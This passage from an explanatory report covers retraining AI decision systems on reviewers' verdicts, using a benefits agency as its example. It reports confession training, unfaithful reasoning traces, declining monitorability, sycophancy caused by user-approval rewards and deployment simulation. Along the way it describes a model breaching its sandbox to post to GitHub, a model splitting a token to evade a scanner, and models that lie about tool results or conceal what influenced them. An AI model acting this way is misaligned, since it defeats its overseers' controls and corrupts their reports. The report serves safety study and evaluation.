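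In all four environments, the software reports immediately whether the attempt succeeded. At the agency, an appeal takes two months, and if the claimant never appeals, there is no outcome. A model reflecting on those claims would be in much the same position as GPT-4 in 2023, though it would probably be a much better model.

### Confessions

In the third arrangement, the deciding model accounts for its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes a test of this arrangement, in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking was trained to produce a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the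 model is not penalized in training for admitting a violation.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence as if it had counted, but the numbers were wrong. In its confession, the model reported that the letter broke the rule.

OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4 percent across tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. It defines a false negative as the model breaking an instruction and then not confessing, so the rate is a share of all answers, not of violations. If the model broke instructions in half of its answers, it failed to confess about 9 percent of its violations, but if it broke them in only a tenth, it failed to confess 44 percent. The agency therefore can't work out from this rate alone what share of bad decisions would go unreported.

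In a second, more encouraging experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool, both for the answers and for the confessions. The answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the judge, but the confessions became more accurate. OpenAI argues that this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a story that holds together. It calls the work a proof of concept, with limited computation and data.

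Nearly all the missed confessions came from honest confusion, where the instructions were unclear or the model hadn't registered its mistake. This is the main limit of confessions for the agency. If a rule forbade refusing the driver while a query was unanswered, the model could well confess to having done so, but it would be unlikely to report that December was a poor guide to his income, because it had no sign that anything was wrong.

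Using confessions for retraining could also make them less informative. If the agency corrected only the faults that the model confessed, each new version would have fewer faults of the kind it reports and just as many of the kind it doesn't. After several rounds, a log with hardly any confessions might mean that the model has improved, or only that its remaining faults are ones it doesn't report. The agency would need people to review a random sample of claims without confessions to find out which.

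### Are the recorded reasons the real ones?

A reasoning trace comes before the decision, so it looks like better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether traces reveal what influenced an answer. The researchers gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once on its own and once with a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. The hint had almost certainly influenced those answers, so a truthful trace would mention it.

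Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of its traces, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. The researchers also trained models in six settings that rewarded following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99 percent of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2 percent of their traces.

The hints were easy to use, which may explain much of the result. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) made the hints harder, so that a model had to work something out before it could use them, and the traces then almost always showed that reasoning. A trace is probably most reliable when the model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer. A model doesn't need to do that to refuse a claim because one number is above a limit, and the driver's postcode could influence the decision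 without appearing in the trace.

Newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its reasoning traces are less useful for checking its behaviour. Astra has more control over what its traces contain and is less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports scores for this control of 16.1 percent for Sol and 60.9 percent for Astra. Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports the decline in monitorability at most output lengths.

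OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its reasoning trace.

This affects model reviewers as well as people. Transluce's rubric treats a trace that contradicts an agent's report as direct evidence, and as one sign of a severe case. If traces become less informative, reviewers using the same rubric will find fewer severe cases even if the agents behave no better. The agency should therefore look closer when a trace is damning, but should not clear the model because a trace looks innocent. To test a suspected influence directly, it can change only the driver's postcode in the file and run the deployed model on the claim again.

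## How verdicts change the next model

Once the reviewers agree that the taxi driver's claim should have gone to an inspector, the agency still has to use their verdict to change later decisions. It can rewrite a rule in the software or edit the text given to the model, neither of which changes the model's weights. It can also train the model on corrected decisions, on pairs of better and worse decisions, or on scores from a second model trained to predict the reviewers' preferences.

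### One verdict, five routes

A new rule in the software around the model is often the quickest fix, but it only catches situations that somebody has thought to describe. The reviewers' rule for self-employed claimants compares the latest month with the average of the previous eleven. A programmer could add this check in an afternoon and remove it if it caused trouble. It wouldn't have helped the driver, because the tax office never replied about January to November and the software would have had no average to compare December with. His case needs another rule, which stops the software from issuing a refusal while a query is unanswered.

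The agency could instead add a sentence to the model's instructions saying that one month is a poor guide to a self-employed person's year. Or it could store the driver's case in a memory and have the software retrieve it whenever a similar claim comes in. Officials can read and delete such text, but the model may ignore it or apply it to the wrong people.

Experiments with this route have had mixed results. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, edited the instructions of a financial platform's customer-service system in three rounds and reran the same 200 old conversations after each. The share of conversations the system handled correctly from start to finish rose from 79.0 to 83.5 percent, though they had based the edits on failures in those same conversations. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, turned users' complaints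 into short rules and showed a model the rules that seemed relevant to each new request. The model did worse with the rules than without them on both types of task they tried. They think a rule drawn from one request often doesn't fit another that merely resembles it.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a fairly small set of examples. For the driver, the example would pair the exact input the model saw with the right action, which is to repeat the query and then send the claim to an inspector. A single example would hardly change the weights, but a hundred similar ones might teach the model to send every taxi driver to an inspector. The agency therefore also needs examples where refusal is correct, such as a driver with the same December earnings whose figures for the other eleven months arrived and were just as high.

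*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically for small language models. For each difficult case, the system writes one corrected example and a similar-looking one with a different right answer. It also takes 10 to 20 percent of the new training set from the old one, because a model trained only on its failures tends to get worse at what it could already do.

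The driver's verdict also provides a pair, with the inspector as the better action and refusal as the worse one. A common way to train on pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(*b*)/π₀(*b*)) − log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*))]).

Here π is the new model's probability for an action, π₀ is the old model's, *b* is the better action and *w* is the worse one. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the old. The loss falls as the better action becomes more likely relative to the worse one, whatever happens to the other actions. Suppose training moves the driver's probabilities from 81 percent refuse, 12 percent inspector and 7 percent pay to 20, 10 and 70 percent. Sending the inspector is now much more likely relative to refusing, so the loss has fallen, but the model now pays most such claims without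 checking them. Wang and colleagues guard against this by adding a second term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the better answer itself.

A small number of pairs can be effective. Wu and colleagues used 117 pairs to train the part of their system that makes the final choice. Fifty-three taught it to ask a question instead of giving a wrong answer, 26 taught it to answer instead of asking needlessly, and 38 replaced one answer with a better one. On 200 conversations they had kept sealed, the share that the system handled correctly throughout rose from 86.5 to 90.5 percent. The gain is eight conversations, and they don't claim it is statistically significant.

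The last route is to train a reward model, a second model that scores each action. Developers usually assume that the chance of a reviewer preferring *b* to *w* is σ(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*w*)), where *r* is the score, so a gap of 2 points means an 88 percent preference. They adjust the reward model until its scores fit the reviewers' choices, then use reinforcement learning to make the deciding model's high-scoring actions more likely. This applies what the reward model learned from a few thousand verdicts, including any mistakes, to the other claims in the log. If the reward model learned from the driver's case that referrals are good in general, training would push the deciding model to refer nearly everyone, and the inspectors' queue would fill up within days.

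The right way to use a verdict depends on what went wrong. In Wu and colleagues' system, reviewers trace each failure to the component that caused it. A missing help article leads to a new article, a misleading rule to a new rule, and a bad final choice to a preference pair. Some of these verdicts take little extra time, because support staff who take over a failed conversation mark the correct article while they help the customer. Tracing failures to components was useful because the component that ranks articles was a bigger problem than the language model. In an early test, replacing the language model changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. After Wu and colleagues retrained the ranking component, it put the right article first for 79.2 percent of questions in the sealed conversations, up from 69.4 percent.

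### Why corrections to the log are valuable

If the agency ignored the log and trained its model on claims that experienced officials have decided, any imperfect copying would lead the model into situations that officials never reach. An official who gets no reply from the tax office asks again. The model didn't, so it had to decide the claim from one month's earnings, and the officials' files contain no example of how to do that.

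Such errors can build up over a long task. Suppose a model imitates an expert and makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps. In the worst case, the first mistake leads to unfamiliar situations, where the model gets every later step wrong. In a task of 20 steps, it would then make about 2 wrong steps on average, compared with 0.2 if it could recover at once. In a task of 40 steps, it would make about 7. In general, if ε is the error rate in situations the expert would reach and *T* is the number of steps, or horizon, the worst-case total grows in proportion to ε*T*².

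Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works like this:

1. Developers train a model on the expert's decisions.
2. They let the model act and record the situations it gets into. In early rounds, the expert may take some of the decisions.
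3. The expert labels each recorded situation with the action they would have taken.
4. The developers add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain the model and repeat the process.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) points out that the model learns from all the data collected so far, whereas most reinforcement learning uses only the newest.

With corrections, the extra errors grow roughly as *u*ε*T*, where ε is now the error rate in situations the model itself reaches and *u* is the most harm a single mistake can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover quickly, *u* is small and the total grows only in proportion to the horizon *T*. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage of corrections disappears. Forgetting to repeat a query is easy to recover from because an official can send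 it again, while refusing a family's only income is closer to a mistake that ruins the task. Ross and his colleagues tested DAgger on a car-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed earlier methods on both.

Reflective retraining is a slow version of the same loop, with a month or more between rounds and reviewers in place of the expert. It also differs from DAgger in which situations get labels. DAgger's guarantee concerns average error over the situations the model reaches, so it requires labels for all of them or for a random sample. If the agency trained only on verdicts from appeals, the model could become very good at contested refusals and stay poor at everything else. The sampling weights used to correct an error estimate can also correct the mix of training examples.

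More recent theory has weakened the contrast between the two growth rates. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Dylan Foster and colleagues proved that plain imitation can also achieve linear growth if the model learns a single policy for all steps and training uses the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. They also showed that, without further assumptions, asking the expert for corrections can't do better. However, their result assumes that the model can reproduce the expert's policy. A model too small to do so will keep getting into situations the expert avoids, however many of the expert's files it studies. The agency's case for using its log therefore depends less on the formula than on whether its officials' files cover the situations its model gets into, which it can check by comparing the two.

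### Approval works as a reward

Most decisions in the log are probably right, so the agency could also train the next model only on the decisions that reviewers approve. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proved that this is a form of reinforcement learning, though it looks like ordinary imitation. It is a special case of REINFORCE, a basic algorithm from 1992, in which an approved decision earns a reward of 1 and a rejected decision earns 0.

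The proof is short. Let *x* be a situation, *y* the model's answer, π(*y*|*x*) the probability of that answer and *R* the reward.

1. REINFORCE tries to maximise the average reward. To do so, it changes the weights in the direction given by the average of *R* × ∇log π(*y*|*x*), where ∇log π(*y*|*x*) is the change in the weights that would most quickly make the answer more likely.
2. Rejected answers have *R* = 0, so they drop out. If reviewers judge *N* answers and approve *N*₊ of them, the direction is 1/*N* times the sum of ∇log π(*y*|*x*) over the approved answers.
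3. Fine-tuning on the approved answers makes them as likely as possible on average. Its direction is 1/*N*₊ times the same sum.
4. The two differ only by the factor *N*₊/*N*, which affects how far the weights move but not which way.

This result is exact while the model being trained is still the one that produced the answers. Corrêa and colleagues extend it to training sets that include approved answers from older versions, which are weighted differently.

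The agency never wrote a reward function, but its review has become one, and the model will learn to do whatever the reviewers approve. If a model learned to match the approved decisions perfectly, its new probability for each action would be proportional to the old probability multiplied by the share of those actions that reviewers approve. Here is what that would do to claims like the driver's under two imaginary teams of reviewers:

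| Action | Old model | Careful team approves | New model | Hurried team approves | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 81% | 30% | 65% | 80% | 89% |
| Inspector | 12% | 90% | 29% | 50% | 8% |
| Pay | 7% | 30% | 6% | 30% | 3% |

The hurried team rejects a fifth of the refusals but half the referrals, perhaps because referrals look like a waste of inspectors' time. Refusals therefore increase, though the team may well believe it is making the model more cautious. A blind spot in the review can therefore make a fault more common, not just leave it uncorrected.

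Even after the careful team's filtering, refusal remains the most likely action. Filtering can only change how often the model takes actions it already takes. If the model never referred anyone to an inspector, reviewers would have no referrals to approve. Training on the reviewers' own corrections doesn't have this limit, but as with filtering, the model learns the reviewers' mistakes along with their insights.

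Filtering was very effective in Corrêa and colleagues' experiments. They gave a small language model 1,000 puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks, fine-tuned it on the solutions that worked, and repeated the process five times. The number of puzzles it solved rose from 52 to 154. When they kept every attempt, right or wrong, the number reached only 79, even though the last model trained on 4,017 attempts, compared with 356 for the last filtered model. They used the same puzzles for training and testing, so some of the gain may come from memorization, but later models also found longer solutions than the first model had. The filter was a program that can tell with certainty whether a solution works, and no such program exists for benefits claims.

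Corrêa and colleagues warn that when ordinary users do the filtering, the reward is hard to inspect and may work against a model's safety training. A GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows how this can happen, although there the developers had deliberately added user approval to the reward. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and it judged that the new ones, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

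Changing the weights on reward signals can reverse a model's behaviour without changing any individual rating. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 4 and a flattering one 2, while clicks give them 2 and 5. If clicks have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer scores 4 − 2*w* and the flattering one 2 + 3*w*. Training favours the candid answer when clicks have less than 40 percent of the weight and the flattering one when they have more, though every click may accurately record what a user liked.

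OpenAI's release tests also didn't check for flattery. The users' ratings couldn't reveal the problem because they had helped cause it. The benefits agency would face the same difficulty if the only people who judged the retrained model were those whose verdicts had trained it.

### Bad lessons in the log

A log also contains cases from which a model should learn nothing, such as claims with missing pages, forged letters or hidden instructions. Atreja and colleagues measured how much harm such cases can do. They made artificial logs for several tasks, corrupted a growing share of the entries, and compared *Pioneer Agent* with a naive method that retrains on everything. On school mathematics problems, the percentages of correct answers were:

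| Training data | Corrupted share of newest log | Naive retraining | *Pioneer Agent* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 0% | 71.6 | 75.9 |
| First log added | 15% | 62.6 | 77.6 |
| Second log added | 25% | 63.3 | 79.1 |
| Third log added | 40% | 64.7 | 81.2 |

The naive method left about 30 percent of the failures on noisy inputs uncorrected, so the model retrained on its own wrong answers. It also gave wrong corrections to about half of the unusable questions. *Pioneer Agent* discarded the unusable questions and could return to an earlier version of the model if a new one was worse. It also normally rejects any version that gets more than two previously correct cases wrong.

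In a separate test where every example had a perfect correction, naive retraining scored 64.4 percent and *Pioneer Agent* scored 72.2. A model trained only on clean examples scored 71.2, so leaving out the corrupted questions accounted for 6.8 of the 7.8 points gained. For the agency, this suggests that a reviewer's most useful verdict is sometimes to exclude a claim from training.

Fastino Labs, the company that sells the system, produced these results from logs its own staff made. The claim in the paper's summary that naive retraining degrades performance by up to 43 points is misleading. That figure is the final gap between the two methods on a set of trivia questions, where the naive model's score fell only from 34.0 percent, before it was trained on any corrupted data, to 33.1 percent at the end.

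Wang and colleagues found that training on carefully prepared corrections can also make a model worse. In their system, UNO, a language model reads a user's complaint, writes down what the user wanted and revises its answer to match. When the researchers fine-tuned two models on pairs of original and revised answers using standard methods, the results were worse than without fine-tuning in 10 of 16 comparisons. One model's score on tasks with long inputs and short answers fell from 46.5 to 32.6 after direct preference optimization (DPO).

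UNO avoids most of this damage by being selective about which cases change the model. It sorts the cases into groups and asks the model to guess, without seeing the complaints, what users in each group would want. If the guesses are close to the real complaints, UNO trains a small set of extra weights on that group. If they are far off, or if that training doesn't help, it leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a separate critic to suggest revisions. With UNO, the same model scored 52.6 on the tasks where DPO had failed. Most of the complaints came from simulated users, though UNO also did better than the alternatives on a set of real conversations.

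UNO treats surprising complaints differently because a model can't distinguish a hard lesson from noise. The verdict on the taxi driver would be surprising because the model had treated December as a normal month. UNO would probably not have trained the deciding model on it, even though this is the type of mistake the agency most needs to correct. If the reviewers write down why they disagreed with the model, someone can check their reasons against the driver's earnings instead of guessing whether the verdict is noise. This is a strong reason to pay for deliberation instead of collecting ratings.

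### Verdicts that contradict each other

Even a set of sensible verdicts can teach a model to contradict itself. Suppose three reviewers vote separately on two reasons and a conclusion, and agree that the conclusion follows only if both reasons are true:

| | December was unusual | An unusual month calls for an inspector | The claim should have gone to an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
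| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. If the agency trained its model on the three majority votes, the training data would contain a contradiction. A joint verdict reached in discussion is safer, because the reviewers can notice the conflict and resolve it.

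Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, showed that language models can pick up inconsistencies in this way, and tested a remedy. They invented a simple language for ordering objects and simulated groups of authors, each with consistent opinions about the order. Models trained on the simulated authors' texts tended to reproduce the majority view on each sentence, and some broke the rules of ordering in as many as one in five cases, for example by placing A before B, B before C, and C before A.

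The remedy was to train each model on its own reasoning. The model started from sentences it strongly believed and wrote texts that spelled out what followed from them. These texts sometimes contained sentences the model had disbelieved, and training on the texts led it to believe those sentences. For models that had learned from 15 authors with very different opinions, violations fell from roughly 15 percent to under 4 percent. Further training on the authors' original texts brought no comparable improvement.

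Betz and Richardson took the idea from reflective equilibrium, and the same objection applies. A model can become more consistent by giving up true beliefs. The agency's model could resolve the conflict between the driver's case and the old rule by concluding that the refusal had been right. Self-training could be useful for finding contradictions among the verdicts, but reviewers should decide which verdict to change. The experiment used a tiny artificial language, and Betz and Richardson leave open whether the method would work for large models trained on ordinary text.

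### A pause and a repair at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company took a model out of use, learned from its bad decisions and put it back. OpenAI says the model, which it built to work alone for very long periods, had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff saw behaviour that none of the pre-release tests had covered.

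In one task, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service. The benchmark's public rules called for posting them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, which was supposed to block outside access, then found one and posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they couldn't get past the sandbox. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

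OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It also found that the model became worse at remembering its instructions during long sessions, and trained it to remember them better. This shows how the reasons in a verdict can shape retraining. Examples of correct posting to Slack might have prevented one incident, whereas better memory for instructions could prevent many others that nobody had seen yet. OpenAI reports that the retrained model stayed within its instructions for longer, and that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

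OpenAI also added a monitor that follows a whole session, instead of judging one action at a time, and can pause the session. In a replay of some of the old situations, the new safeguards missed only minor misbehaviour. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious attempts to get round the safeguards over the next several weeks.

The account gives no figures, and OpenAI changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls at about the same time. The replay tested the safeguards as a whole, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the retraining contributed. Also, the period without serious incidents covers only this model's internal use. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in one day after publishing the account.

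### Keeping some verdicts back

To find out whether the new model has learned the point about irregular incomes, the agency needs verdicts on similar claims that were left out of training. If the driver's claim was in the training set, a correct decision on it shows only that the model can remember his case. Verdicts are expensive, so developers are tempted to train on all of them, which would leave none for this test.

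An insurer could set aside, say, 600 of each month's 3,000 verdicts for testing before training starts. It should choose them at random but keep closely related claims in the same set. If a driver claimed in January and again in February, having the January claim in the training set would give away the answer to the February claim in the test set.

A test set also becomes less reliable as it is reused to choose between models. Suppose the agency trains ten candidate models, each of which would handle 90 percent of claims correctly in the long run. On a test of 200 claims, their scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If their mistakes were unrelated, the best of the ten would score about 93 percent on average, and an agency that picked it would mistake the extra three points for a real improvement. This chance gain is most of the size of the four-point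 gain that Wu and colleagues measured with 200 conversations. They protected their result by not using those conversations for training pairs or to choose between versions of the trained model.

Serious errors are the hardest to divide between training and testing. If reviewers find only three or four a year in their random samples, each one they keep for testing leaves one fewer for training. The agency can write variations of each case for training and keep the original for the test. Or it can train on the cause of the error, as OpenAI did, and use the incident itself as a check.

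### Rules on planned changes

Some regulators want to know in advance how a model will change. In the United States, makers of medical devices often need a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change to a device's software, which would slow the release of a model that improves every few months. Since the end of 2022, the law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

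The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, whenever somebody modifies it substantially. For systems that continue to learn after they go on the market, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Providers of systems like the agency's carry out this assessment themselves, so the provision mainly obliges them to write down their plans.

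Both rules suit a regular cycle of review and retraining, because a provider can fix the procedure years ahead. It can promise to draw verdicts from a random sample, to keep a fifth of them for testing and to reject any candidate that does worse for pensioners. But it can't know in advance what the reviewers will conclude, and their most important conclusions are the least likely to fit the plan. A plan to retrain the model on new verdicts about irregular incomes would cover the driver's case. But if the reviewers decided that the model should no longer refuse claims, only pay or refer them, that would change what the system is for, and the provider would probably need a new assessment.

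### Systems that never stop learning

All of this assumes that the weights stay fixed between versions. Some researchers expect future AI agents to learn continually, updating their weights or a stored memory as they work. Such a system has no obvious point at which to pause for review. A forum post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, argues that developers would lose final control over the model. At present, they can finish training with safety measures, test the result and release exactly what they tested. A system that keeps learning may differ more and more from the version that passed.

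Developers would also lose control over what the model learns. They can choose the examples for a planned round of training, but an agent that learns on the job learns to do well at whatever the job rewards. The post compares this to people who become less honest about how they spend their time when their employers reward billable hours. If the agency's model learned every day from how fast it closed claims, it would learn that refusing a claim closes it faster than referring it. A model might also act to influence its own retraining.

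The post suggests several ways to reduce the danger. Developers can limit how far the system may move from the version they tested. They can have it store its lessons as text, so officials can read and delete them. They can test copies of the system at regular intervals, although this is expensive and months of accumulated memory are hard to imitate in a test. They can also give the system a short round of training each day in the values they want, before it returns to work.

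A daily round of this kend would give the agency a point at which to review decisions, but too little time to do it. The driver's appeal took about two months, and by then the model would have changed some sixty times, so a verdict on his claim would concern a version that no longer exists. A sample of 3,000 claims from one month would describe thirty different models. The objection is serious for systems that change their weights without limit, and the post expresses the hope that companies won't release such systems to the public. It is much weaker for a system that keeps its weights fixed and writes its lessons down, because reviewers can treat each new lesson as a decision and judge it before the system relies on it.

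## Testing the retrained model on logged situations

The verdicts that the benefits agency kept back can show whether the candidate model has learned the lesson about irregular incomes. They show much less about the other effects of training, because reviewers judged only a few thousand claims and training can change how a model handles any claim. To check for these effects, the agency can replay a wider set of old claims with the candidate and compare its actions with the deployed model's.

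### A replay of 1,000 claims

Suppose the agency draws 1,000 claims at random from last month's log, leaving out any it used for training. It runs the candidate on them with letters and payments switched off, so that nothing reaches a claimant. The results might look like this:

| Deployed model's action | Candidate refuses | Candidate sends to inspector | Candidate pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
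| Refused | 181 | 16 | 3 | 200 |
| Sent to inspector | 2 | 74 | 4 | 80 |
| Paid | 5 | 10 | 705 | 720 |
| Total | 188 | 100 | 712 | 1,000 |

The candidate acted differently on 40 claims. Retraining didn't cause all of these changes, because the models choose partly by chance. The deployed model gave refusal a propensity of 0.81 in the taxi driver's case, so the same model would treat him differently in about one replay in five. To measure how many answers change by chance, the agency can replay the deployed model on the claims it already decided. If that changes only 15 answers, retraining probably explains a good part of the candidate's 40. For a single claim, propensities are more informative than one answer. If the candidate's propensity to refuse the driver is 0.05, training has clearly changed how it treats him.

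Reviewers then judge the 40 changed claims without knowing which model chose which action. Any errors on claims where the models agree count equally against both, so they don't affect the comparison. Suppose the candidate corrected 11 mistakes and made 4 new ones, and the other 25 changes were between two acceptable actions. It would then make 7 fewer errors per 1,000 claims. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 about 12 percent of the time. The reviewers should also check whether the four new mistakes have something in common, such as all involving pensioners.

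The agency can also use the replay to estimate the inspectors' future workload. Referrals rose from 80 to 100 per 1,000 claims, which would mean 2,000 more inspections a month.

However, reviewers can't tell from a changed answer how the claimant would have responded to it. The candidate sends the driver's claim to an inspector, but the log contains only his response to a refusal, which was to appeal. He might have shown the inspector his accounts and received his money within a week, or he might have missed the appointment and lost his claim. Reviewers can judge from the evidence whether a referral was the better choice, but they can only estimate whether it would have left him better off.

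### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI uses replay to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Developers sample recent conversations with the deployed model. They cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, which leaves the opening of a conversation.
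2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The developers add any new kinds to their list of known faults and write instructions for an AI grader to detect each fault. They then freeze the instructions. The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast for that fault.
5. After release, the developers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

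The last step makes this more demanding than an ordinary safety test, because the developer forecasts how many unsafe answers users will see, such as 10 per 100,000, and that forecast can turn out to be wrong. A developer who reports that a model gave safe answers to 95 percent of difficult prompts hasn't made such a forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Graders looked for 20 types of fault. Eleven concerned harmful content or harmful effects on users, such as hate, sexual material or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine included inventing tool results and claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done.

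OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It also left out business customers, its own staff and any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore apply to a fairly simple part of ChatGPT's use. The agency couldn't leave out attachments, because claimants send most of their evidence that way.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecasting error of a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. This is accurate enough to distinguish a rare fault from a common one, but OpenAI adds that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

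Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that have caused trouble before. The existing test covers only nine of the faults. Across three releases, the real rates of these nine faults changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and the existing test did so in 7.

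The gap between the simulation and the difficult prompts looks smaller in the case-by-case results. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts had drawn no unsafe answers from any of the models and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the prompts 7 times out of 10. A test on which every model gets a perfect score is of little use for forecasting, but that is a different weakness from predicting the wrong direction. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16.

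The simulation had more trouble against a much cheaper method, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this method for GPT-5.4, and the results did not support it. They scored each forecast by

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]/*N*,

where *p* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of times the fault occurred in *N* real replies. A lower score means that the forecast made the real count less surprising. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 faults but slightly worse on average.

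Three faults largely decided that average. This table shows their rates per 100,000 replies, as Williams and colleagues report them:

| Fault | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation accurately predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, which reusing the old rate would have missed. But it forecast far too few fabricated facts, and the two results nearly cancelled out when the simulation was compared with reusing the old rates. Most of its remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched the web. The real rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast, whereas the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of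 only about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current system.

The simulation was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. A developer can't know before release which group a fault will fall into. Still, old rates can't show that a fault is about to become more common, so the simulation is worth running even if it is no more accurate on average.

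### Blinded forecasts and new faults

The GPT-5.4 forecasts were blinded, meaning that the researchers fixed them before looking at the real rates. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, but made the simulation more realistic after GPT-5.4 had come out and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they looked at the real rates. The new forecasts are a fair test of the improved method, but OpenAI couldn't have used them to decide whether to release the model.

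The update changed the result of the comparison with difficult prompts. The *p*-value, which is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the simulation had no advantage, was 0.13 for the original forecasts and 0.006 for the updated ones. The researchers then found a mistake in their analysis that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. After they corrected it, the simulation was closer on six of the nine faults and the *p*-value was 0.047. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues say that nobody should treat this result as confirmation. The evidence that the simulation estimates rates better than difficult prompts is modest.

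Their third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in real GPT-5.4 conversations at a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000 or more. Behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the 700,000 conversations they examined, and they assumed that their audit would find anything that appeared at least ten times. The audit found no new kind, so the hypothesis held. This result is weak evidence of how well a simulation finds new faults, because there were apparently none for it to miss.

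Better evidence comes from GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared. When the researchers later simulated that release, their audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI would have learned of it in time. But this is only one fault, it was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it.

Comparing the rates can also miss grading errors, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the rate measured in real use. If a grader missed half of all lies, both rates would be half their true values and would still match. A match shows that the simulation resembles real use, but people still have to check the graders.

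### Separating a bad simulation from changed users

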